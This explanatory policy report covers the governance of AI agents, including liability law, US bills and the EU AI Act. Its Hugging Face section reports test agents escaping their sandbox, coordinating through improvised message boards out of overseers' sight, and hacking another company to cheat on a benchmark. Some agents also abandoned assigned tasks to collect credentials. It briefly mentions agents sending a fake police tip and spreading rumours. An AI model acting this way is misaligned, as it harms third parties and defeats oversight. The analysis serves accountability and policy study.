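# Governing autonomous AI agents through safety rules, certification and new oversight jobs

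## What AI agents are and how they can be governed

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, without a person directing each step. A chatbot can recommend a flight and leave a person to decide whether to book it, while an agent can book the flight itself with somebody's money. Most laws on harm and responsibility deal with either tools that people use or people whom a court can hold to account, and an agent fits neither category well.

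AI agents have no settled definition. In *Governing AI Agents*, Mohanty (2026) declines to offer one, arguing that the systems change too fast for a fixed definition to last. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that searches a website or charges a card. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 public tools by whether they let an agent read, reason or act. Action tools rose from 27% of total use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, but Stein inferred use from downloads, so some of those tools may never have run.

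An agent's tools determine what it can do. Stein points out that how much it does on its own depends on how someone has configured it. The same coding agent can ask before every command or carry out a long job from a single prompt. This matters for regulation because a company can ship an agent with cautious settings that its customer can switch off.

### A trip, from instruction to payment

Suppose a travel company offers its customers a booking agent. A software firm (the agent builder) built the agent around a language model from an AI laboratory (the model developer). The word "developer" covers both. The travel company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own services, and the customer is the user. An employee who watches for odd bookings and can stop them is an overseer. Third parties are people or organisations that never agreed to the agent's use, such as another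 customer whose passport details the agent pastes into the wrong form, or a company whose systems an agent breaks into, as in the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The customer asks for a trip to Lisbon from 9 to 12 March for under £600, paid for with a saved card. The request doesn't specify whether £600 has to cover the hotel, so an error can already enter at this stage. The user controls the wording, while the developer controls whether the model notices the gap and asks. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, raises the question of which of them should have taken more care, and the law has no ready answer. Agents do sometimes ask. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though not necessarily at the right moments.

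The agent then works in a loop. The model writes a request, such as a flight search for certain dates. The builder's software runs the search and returns the results, which the model reads before writing its next request. The model may misread a date or invent a baggage allowance, and only the model developer can make the model itself less prone to such errors. The builder controls which tools the agent can use and what the software checks before carrying out a request. Outsiders can also interfere. For example, a hotel's web page may contain hidden text that instructs the agent to do something else, an attack known as prompt injection. Stein notes that an agent on the open web is more likely to encounter such text, but can act on it only if it has the tools to do so.

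Mistakes also spread down the chain. If the agent reads 9/3 as 3 September, the flight, hotel and airport transfer will all be wrong in the same way, which makes the error harder to spot. An industry leader whom Mohanty interviewed described the damage as the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps. That is a fair approximation for short chains. If each step fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ steps is $1-(1-p)^n$. A 1% error rate over 20 steps gives 18%, close to the 20% from multiplication. Over 100 steps the chance is 63%, while multiplication gives 100%. Real errors are not independent, and agents catch some of their own, so the formula is only a rough guide to how the risk grows with the number of steps.

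At the payment stage, the travel company decides whether the agent must show the user the itinerary and wait for approval, and whether it has a spending limit. The user decides whether to read the itinerary. Once the agent has bought a non-refundable fare, noticing a mistake won't get the money back. Finally, the agent reports what it has done. This report can also be wrong. For example, it may confirm a hotel room when the payment failed. Anyone trying to work out later what happened depends on the log, and in this example the travel company decides what the log includes and how long to keep it.

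### Approving each action or stepping in

The itinerary screen is an example of prior approval, in which a person must agree before the system acts. Under supervision by exception, the system acts alone, and a person steps in after an alert or when something looks wrong.

By default, Claude Code requires approval before each action, but Anthropic's data show that many users move away from approving actions one by one. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

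Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still watch the agent, but in a different way. That may be right, but a count of interruptions is fairly weak evidence for it. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Neither figure measures how many bad actions went unnoticed. Programmers can also usually reverse a bad edit, so a late intervention does them less harm than it would someone whose agent had bought the wrong plane ticket.

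Prior approval works only if the person has the time and knowledge to judge each request, and a long task can produce a great many. Anthropic also looked at its public API, the channel through which other companies' software uses its models. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Supervision by exception depends on an alert that arrives in time and an action that someone can still stop or undo. By Anthropic's estimate only 0.8% of actions on the API were irreversible, which sounds negligible, but in its sample of just under a million calls that makes about 8,000. (Claude itself did the classifying, with a limited view of what happened downstream.)

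A deployer can combine the two, letting the agent search freely but requiring approval before it pays. Some companies seem to be moving back towards approval. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy agents. The share of respondents that allowed certain changes to live software based only on automated checks, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a steep drop in one month may be partly due to differences in who responded.

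### How long and how widely agents work alone

The best-known measure of what agents can do unaided is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. It therefore measures how hard the tasks are, and the agent may finish them in far less time. METR's latest results, published in November 2026, show that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that the leading models can finish tasks that would take a person several working days (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes one such task, in which the models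 had to design AI evaluations for METR's own use, and METR's staff judged none of the results good enough.

The 50% success rate in the definition is too low for governance. No travel company could run a booking agent that failed half its customers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) required 80% success and used OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's work. He found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, dozens of times shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. Both sets of figures can be correct, because real work is messier than a benchmark.

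Agents are quickly getting better at real work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that agents completed 46% of research tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. These tasks would take a person two to four hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Because a good score on one type of work is a poor guide to performance on another, an agent meant to book trips has to be tested on that task.

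Use of AI agents is spreading unevenly. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Many firms that have agents do not let them act. *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) found that every wholesale firm surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited their agents to looking things up.

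### Four instruments

Rules on design and use set out how companies must build or run an agent. For example, they may require a spending limit, an off switch or a person's approval before payment. These rules must be precise enough that an inspector and the company would agree on whether the company has complied. "Appropriate human oversight" is too vague until someone specifies which actions need a person and what that person must be able to see and stop. The rules must also bind whoever controls the agent's settings. If they bind only the builder, a travel company using the agent could remove the safeguards by editing a configuration file.

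Certification is a formal finding, by the maker or an outside body, that a system or person meets a stated standard. If certification is a condition of use, it needs a tester with the skill and access to do the work, preferably one that does not depend on the maker for income. Outside testing was scarce in early 2025. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a public index of 67 agents in which fewer than 10% of developers reported external safety evaluations and fewer than 20% disclosed a formal safety policy, though developers may have done more than they disclosed. A certificate also covers only the system that was tested, so the builder can make it out of date by swapping in a newer model.

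A monitoring duty requires a company to watch a system in use, keep records and report serious incidents. For this to work, the records have to exist and the duty has to fall on someone who can make sense of them. Anthropic states that it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session, so a model developer in its position may see a flight search and a card payment as unrelated events, while the travel company can see the whole trip. Regulators can also monitor agents from outside, as in a trial with the UK's financial authorities that included Stein's count of payment tools. Such tracking can give them early warning of which agents are spreading, but they can't use it to tell that a particular booking went wrong.

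Liability is the obligation to compensate someone for harm. It applies after the harm occurs, but the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. To get compensation, an injured person must have suffered a kind of harm that the law recognises and must identify a defendant who can pay. Interface explains that agents make this hard because many firms contribute to one agent, so it may be impossible to attribute the failure to any of them, and the injured person may not even know that an agent was involved. Insurance can help ensure that victims are paid. Under the UK's scheme for automated vehicles, the insurer compensates the victim promptly and then recovers the cost from the party responsible. Interface suggests a similar scheme for agents.

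The instruments also support one another. Logs that a company keeps under a monitoring duty can become evidence in a lawsuit. Interface notes that courts look to industry standards, official guidance and legal requirements when deciding what counts as reasonable care. Where those are vague, the injured person has less to cite in court.

### Three standards of liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Suppose the travel company learns that its agent sometimes sends passport scans to the wrong hotel, but leaves it running. A customer who then loses money to a fraudster has a plausible claim, because the company could foresee the harm and did nothing. But the customer generally has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Proving this may be the hardest part of the case when even the agent's maker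 cannot fully explain or predict its behavior.

Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The rule has traditionally applied to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where a firm that cracks a neighbour's wall pays for the damage however careful it was. If the rule applied to agents, injured people would not have to argue about how a model works internally. The objection is that a careful company would pay for an accident just as a careless one does, which could deter small firms from offering agents. If developers and deployers can prevent most of the harm, strict liability gives them a strong reason to do so, but otherwise it works more like compulsory insurance.

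Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, legally responsible for wrongs committed by someone acting for it. When a shop's delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the job, the shop pays, even if it hired and trained the driver well. An AI agent also acts on someone's behalf, but a court or legislature would have to extend the doctrine to cover it, because the doctrine requires a wrong by whoever is acting, and software is not a legal person that can commit one. The ordinary rule for employers already covers a human overseer, such as an employee of the travel company who carelessly approves a bad booking.

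Suppose a rule requires a travel company to have a person approve every booking above £500 that its AI agent proposes. The rule creates work for an approver, who may face several hundred itineraries a day, but leaves open who bears the loss when the approver accepts the wrong one. Four questions help find such gaps in any rule: what it requires, whom it binds, what job it creates, and who pays when the agent causes harm anyway.

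## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026 and who is liable when an agent breaks the law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, although no person had told them to. If an OpenAI employee had done this, prosecutors could have charged the employee under federal hacking law, and Hugging Face might have been able to sue OpenAI. It is uncertain whether either a prosecution or a lawsuit is possible when an agent does the hacking.

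### What the companies disclosed

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. OpenAI meant the test to run without internet access, and it gave the models weaker safeguards than the customer versions have to measure their full ability. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI's longer account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the break-in to the unreleased model, which the company had built for internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part, which included copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

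The agents searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

OpenAI had some warning before the intrusion. In late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service, security staff opened an incident, fixed what they had found and let the tests resume. The people leading that response didn't know about the message board the agents had improvised. By 8 July the agents had a new one, and between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face.

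Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July. Its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, found that more than 1,200 agents had used the message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). About 700 of them carried out the attack, running code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and taking full control of one. They also obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's internal messaging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models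 that users download. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services.

Neither company gave a figure for the damage in its statement. The damage seems to have been modest compared with what 700 capable intruders could have done, which matters legally because compensation is usually based on the harm that occurred.

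OpenAI locked away the research model, paused some training and held back its largest planned training run. Its monitoring software now pages on-call researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would handle a different one.

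AI companies have since disclosed more cases in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A petition to Congress, Resistbot's *Pass Federal AI Liability Law to Hold Companies Accountable for AI Hacks*, states that Anthropic's internal review found breaches of three companies that had gone unnoticed for months. A petition is a weak source for such details, but Reuters, in a story about the European Commission's plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, also reported that Anthropic had disclosed hacking by its agents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

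### The intent gap in hacking law

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its central offences cover a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or who knowingly sends code to cause damage. The agents' access to Hugging Face was plainly unauthorised, but it is hard to find a person who intended it.

One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others refused to take part, one because the attack was "clearly infrastructure hacking". A prosecutor would show such notes to a jury if an employee had written them, but software can't be a defendant, and the text a model produces while reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives its behaviour.

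That leaves OpenAI as the possible defendant. US courts generally treat an employee's intent as the company's if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Prosecutors would therefore need to show that someone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and neither company's account suggests that anyone did. The team that saw agents reaching the internet in May may have known that the isolation had gaps, but knowing that is different from intending a break-in at another company six weeks later.

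Hugging Face would have the same problem if it sued under the Act. Victims can claim compensation only for a violation, so the claim depends on somebody's intent. The Act also rules out claims for negligent software design, which is roughly what a victim of a runaway agent would want to allege.

According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thinks current law may hold nobody responsible when an agent does something for which a court would convict a person. The fake police tip shows that this gap extends beyond hacking, since false reporting is generally a crime only if the person knows the report is false. Ayres and Balkin argue more generally in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that where liability depends on intention, using an AI agent may in effect give people immunity. They would judge the people who use such systems by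 objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care.

Another option is to treat the agent's apparent intention as legally relevant and attribute it to the people behind the agent. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that this has the same practical effect as making AI a legal person, without giving it any moral standing. The approach is fairly attractive for compensation but harder to accept in criminal law, because an engineer could be punished for an intention that only the software had.

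### Trying the ordinary law of harm

Negligence doesn't require intent, so Hugging Face's claim would turn on how careful OpenAI had been and on what kind of loss followed.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it would struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable. Its better argument is that it had tested the isolation and the agents got past it through flaws nobody knew about. Hugging Face could respond with evidence from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI had software that monitored models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It had also seen agents break the rules in May, and it restarted the tests in July without working out what they had been doing. A court could well find that careless, although warnings are easier to recognize in hindsight.

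The kind of loss Hugging Face suffered may be a bigger obstacle to a negligence claim. US negligence law allows compensation for injury and property damage, but many courts refuse it for purely financial loss when the parties have no contract or special relationship. Staff time, forensic bills and replaced credentials may all count as purely financial. OpenAI could also point to weaknesses in Hugging Face's security, which in most states would reduce any award.

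The legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends, with reservations, negligence as the law for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which agents run. He expects tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, to govern frontier AI until legislatures regulate it more firmly. He describes tort law as society's most general legal mechanism for serious risks of physical injury. An agent that disabled a hospital's equipment would fit that description much better than one that copied datasets.

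Product liability makes sellers of defective products liable to bystanders as well as buyers. It largely fails here because the model that did most of the damage was never for sale. A claim over GPT-5.6 Sol would be easier, but OpenAI was running it in a configuration that customers don't get. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product at all. The AI LEAD Act, a separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would settle that by classifying AI systems as products, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Even then, a claimant would still have to prove a defect, and for faulty design many states use a cost-benefit test that comes close to negligence.

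Vicarious liability seems the most natural fit, since the agents were working on a task that OpenAI had given them. It doesn't yet extend to software, but courts or legislatures could apply the same reasoning to AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) finds the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, helpful for deciding when those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents should be liable. *Acting with AI* (2026) identifies the factors that would matter, including control, authorisation and how far the agent departed from its assigned task.

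On that last factor, the intrusion could go either way. Employers are usually liable when a worker does the job by forbidden means, but not when the worker abandons it for a project of their own. Most of the agents were cheating on the test they had been set, which looks like doing the job by forbidden means. But some had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and credentials for the group, and one noted that it had "diverged" from its original task. A court would have to decide whether 700 agents with different tasks and a shared message board were still doing the work OpenAI had assigned.

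### The White House case for lawsuits

The Trump administration has largely favored liability over new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control.

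A reasonable argument for this is that regulators writing rules in early 2026 would probably not have thought to ban improvised message boards, whereas a court can judge whatever happened. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the common law is flexible enough for courts to apply old principles of liability to new situations. Republican senators at the hearing also stressed the need to keep up with China, and they fear that regulation would make this harder.

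But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if the lawsuit could succeed. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt current law is strong enough, and notes that few precedents establish who pays or how careful a developer must be. Both the developer and the user shape what an agent does, so each can blame the other. OpenAI was both in the Hugging Face case, which makes it simpler than most. Ohm wanted new legislation. According to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he proposed letting victims of an agent's cyberattack sue developers and deployers under the hacking law, in addition to bringing civil claims under existing law. He also recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death. Only the hacking-law proposal would have helped Hugging Face, since nobody was hurt.

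On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's latest disclosure by telling companies that they must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy the harm. It threatened unspecified consequences. But Ohm had told senators nine days earlier that current law doesn't require AI companies to report when someone hacks their frontier models or hostile forces exploit them. Without a law that defines an incident and sets a deadline, companies can't be sure what to report, and the government may have little to enforce.

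The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a stronger legal basis for action because it can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices without proving intent. Ohm named this power as one basis for holding AI companies to account. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and was seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Such an inquiry can uncover facts that a private claimant would struggle to get. It is less useful for obtaining compensation, because the FTC usually ends a case with an order about future conduct and generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice.

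### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would change who is liable in different ways. In the Hawley–Murphy bill, the "operator" is whoever runs the agent, which can be a deployer or a user.

| Bill | Who answers | Standard | Consequence | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operators and developers | Operators: knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers: lacked reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Criminal and civil liability | Announced 1 October 2026 |
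| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Liable even if they took reasonable care | Compensation for those harmed | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Leading AI developers | Must be able to shut models down, obey government orders to do so and report incidents | Up to $20 million per violation | Introduced in the House, summer 2026 |

The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report, gives the fullest description of the bill's tests. OpenAI would have a decent defence as an operator, because liability would require it to have known that its agents would recklessly cause damage, and the people in charge in July apparently did not grasp what was going on. It would be much more exposed to liability as a developer. It clearly knew that its models could hack, so the case would depend on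 whether its safeguards were reasonable, and its own report would be the main evidence against it.

The bill therefore closes the intent gap by replacing intent with something close to negligence. That standard is ordinary in civil cases but severe in criminal ones, especially as Senator Chris Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Hawley has spoken of "reckless" design, which would require a company to have consciously ignored a serious risk. Which standard developers face will depend on the wording Congress adopts.

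It is slightly unclear whether the bill has been introduced. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, announced it on 1 October. The same day, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described it as introduced, but LaCasse wrote a day later that the senators had announced plans to introduce it.

Representative Lori Trahan has released the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) as a discussion draft, a version for comment that comes before a formal bill. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. By Stanciuc's account, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, so Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. It would still have to prove that OpenAI's agents were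 responsible for the intrusion, which OpenAI has admitted, and that it suffered a loss the law covers. The definition of harm would be decisive, because a statute limited to injury and property damage would not help Hugging Face.

Although it comes from a Democrat, this proposal is closer to Bessent's statement about creators than existing law is. If the administration wants developers to pay for the harm their agents cause, strict liability does that more directly than a law that requires victims to prove carelessness.

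The AI Kill Switch Act would apply before or during an incident and would not compensate the victim. According to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, the Department of Homeland Security could order leading AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Companies would have to keep the technical means to comply, so in practice it would be somebody's job to be reachable and able to stop a model.

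A shutdown order would have come too late in July. OpenAI could already stop its agents, and began doing so on 19 July, after its alert went off. Until then it didn't know it needed to, and neither Hugging Face nor the government could have told it, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents they were. A duty to report incidents might have helped more, if it had covered what OpenAI's staff saw in May or the outage on 4 July. If it had covered only harm to outsiders, OpenAI would not have had to report anything until after the break-in.

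The penalty also depends on what counts as a violation. A company that ignores an order for ten days could owe $200 million if each day is a separate violation, but no more than $20 million if the whole episode counts once, which a leading developer might treat as a cost of business. Representative Ted Lieu was still pressing for the bill's passage in a 6 August interview, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

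### Objections to strict liability

Cost is the objection that matters most to small companies. OpenAI could easily pay Hugging Face's forensic bill, but one serious accident might bankrupt a start-up, and without insurance the victim would then collect nothing. Liability can also change which products get built. Kolt argues that if courts applying negligence law expected more care from makers of specialised agents, well-resourced developers such as OpenAI and Google might avoid building them. Strict liability could have the same effect on any agent whose possible harm exceeds what its maker earns from it.

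When the maker doesn't pay for the harm, the victim does, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Weil has argued in earlier work that training and deploying advanced AI should count as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would let courts apply strict liability without new legislation. He would also allow punitive damages after a near miss, to reflect the much larger harm that the company risked. In the Hugging Face case, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", ordinary compensation would reflect only the limited damage that the agents did.

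Liability rules are harder to apply to open models. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor or recall it. Holding developers strictly liable for everything that follows could stop any company with money to lose from publishing open models. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, arguing that they strengthen defence and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the opposite.

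Hugging Face's experience partly supports the companies. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A liability rule that had driven such models off the market would have slowed Hugging Face's analysis. Legislators could soften the rule by moving liability to whoever removes a model's safeguards, though that person may be impossible to find.

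The last objection is that liability discourages disclosure. OpenAI published a frank account of missed warnings and absent monitors, and a company facing billions in damages might publish much less. But strict liability doesn't make every admission more expensive. What the company knew and failed to do matters less than it would under negligence, and the most damaging fact is that the agents were the company's. Hugging Face hadn't been able to establish whose agents they were when it announced the intrusion. A developer that kept quiet might never face a claim, so strict liability for agents probably needs an enforceable duty to report alongside it.

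### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Finding the owner is also the central problem in the Canine Agentic Framework, a proposal from Harvard. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, developed it with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the AI scientist Josh Joseph, and explained it in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). The framework sorts agents by how dangerous they are and by how "domesticated" they are, meaning how firmly a responsible person controls them.

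In Weinstock's comparison of AI agents to animals, a Pomeranian has an owner and does little harm, like the Air Canada chatbot that offered a customer a discount the airline didn't want to honour. A pit bull, such as a military AI system, also has an owner but can do great damage. A fox is a nuisance without an owner, like the coding agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its work. A wolf is dangerous and has no owner, like an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet and can't be traced to anybody.

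Different rules would apply to each. A bank's website might turn away any agent without a digital "collar" identifying its owner, and a shop might let agents browse but not buy. For agents with no owner, Weinstock is open to something like incorporation, so that a victim could sue the agent itself. This would help only if the agent had assets or insurance, so the proposal would need to require one or the other.

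Weinstock takes inspiration from the Charter of the Forest, an English law of 1217 (he places it in the 12th century). To protect the king's deer, people living in certain forest areas had to have three claws cut from each dog's forefoot so that it couldn't chase game. Officials inspected the dogs every three years, and the owner of an unclipped one paid three shillings. This was a design rule with periodic inspection and a fixed fine, and officials could enforce it before a dog had killed any deer.

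Under this scheme, OpenAI's agents were pit bulls because they were dangerous and had an owner, but for several days they looked like wolves to Hugging Face. A collar wouldn't have changed that, because an agent that breaks in has no reason to show one. Collars would work better for honest agents that use a website openly, like the travel company's booking agent, when the website wants to know whom to charge or hold responsible.

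Later English law deals more directly with compensation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is strictly liable for the damage it does. For other animals, liability generally depends on whether the keeper knew of the particular animal's dangerous traits. According to the paper, this knowledge requirement is a weakness when applied to AI, because an agent may behave well until it first causes harm, and a user who had no warning would not be liable.

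OpenAI would find that defence difficult. It was testing its models because they might be dangerous, and in May its staff had seen agents escape their restrictions. Another rule in the 1971 Act could also apply to Weinstock's stray agents, which keep running after everyone has forgotten them. Under the Act, a keeper who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper until somebody else takes it on. Applied to agents, that rule would give whoever launched one a good reason to switch it off.

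## How the EU AI Act applies to agents

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mainly sets duties that companies must meet before and while they sell or use an AI system, whereas the bills in Congress mostly deal with who pays after an agent has done damage. The Act has no separate category for agents. How strict the duties are depends on what the system is for. The strictest, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, don't start until December 2027.

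### Classes based on purpose

The Act bans a few practices, such as manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. One is AI in products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. The other is AI meant for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and border control.

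Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. For an agent, this is usually the agent builder.

Two agents with the same technology can therefore fall into different classes. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes has to meet only transparency duties (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). The travel company's booking agent would also fall outside the high-risk class, even though it spends people's money.

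A single agent can also move between risk classes as its task changes. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a tool that ranks job seekers for an employer is high-risk, but one that ranks vacancies for a job seeker is not, because the job seeker controls it and the employer never sees the result. A general-purpose assistant could do either task, depending only on the prompt.

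Companies that sell general-purpose agents have difficulty settling the intended purpose because they must do so before they know what customers will ask for. If a provider presents its agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. For example, banning recruitment uses in the terms of service won't help if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs.

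A customer can also acquire the provider's duties. Suppose the provider of an office agent has clearly ruled out recruitment, but a small firm sets the agent up to screen applicants anyway. Under Article 25, the firm has changed the agent's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Few small firms could handle the resulting compliance burden. It is less clear whether the same applies to a manager who pastes in 40 CVs on a single occasion and asks for the best five. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will need to address such cases.

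A high-risk agent remains high-risk even if a person approves its choices. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and that high-risk systems need human oversight anyway.

### Agents with several parts

A system with an Annex III use can fall outside the high-risk class if it plays only a minor part in the decision. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished, look for unusual patterns in past human decisions or prepare for a later assessment. In hiring, the European Commission would exempt software that schedules interviews, acknowledges applications or checks that a lawyer belongs to the bar. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or likely performance at work.

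A builder could try to exploit the exemption for minor tasks by splitting a hiring agent into modules that each do one. The Commission would therefore treat linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This explicitly includes agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A scheduling module could keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't affect the assessment of candidates.

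The draft is slightly inconsistent on this point. One paragraph denies the exemption to any part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whatever their purpose. Under a literal reading, a calendar tool would lose its exemption because an agent uses it. The narrower version makes more sense, and the Commission can still fix the wording. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow them.

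### Duties on high-risk systems

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those for risk management, data quality, accuracy and security. This is a form of certification, but for most Annex III uses, including hiring, Article 43 lets the provider do the assessment itself. Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already require outside assessment. Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker, but it lets the company selling the agent decide whether it passes.

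Technical standards should make these assessments less subjective, because authorities will presume that a provider that follows the standards complies with the Act. European standards bodies were aiming to finish them by the end of 2026, but Nannini and colleagues note that most were still working drafts early that year.

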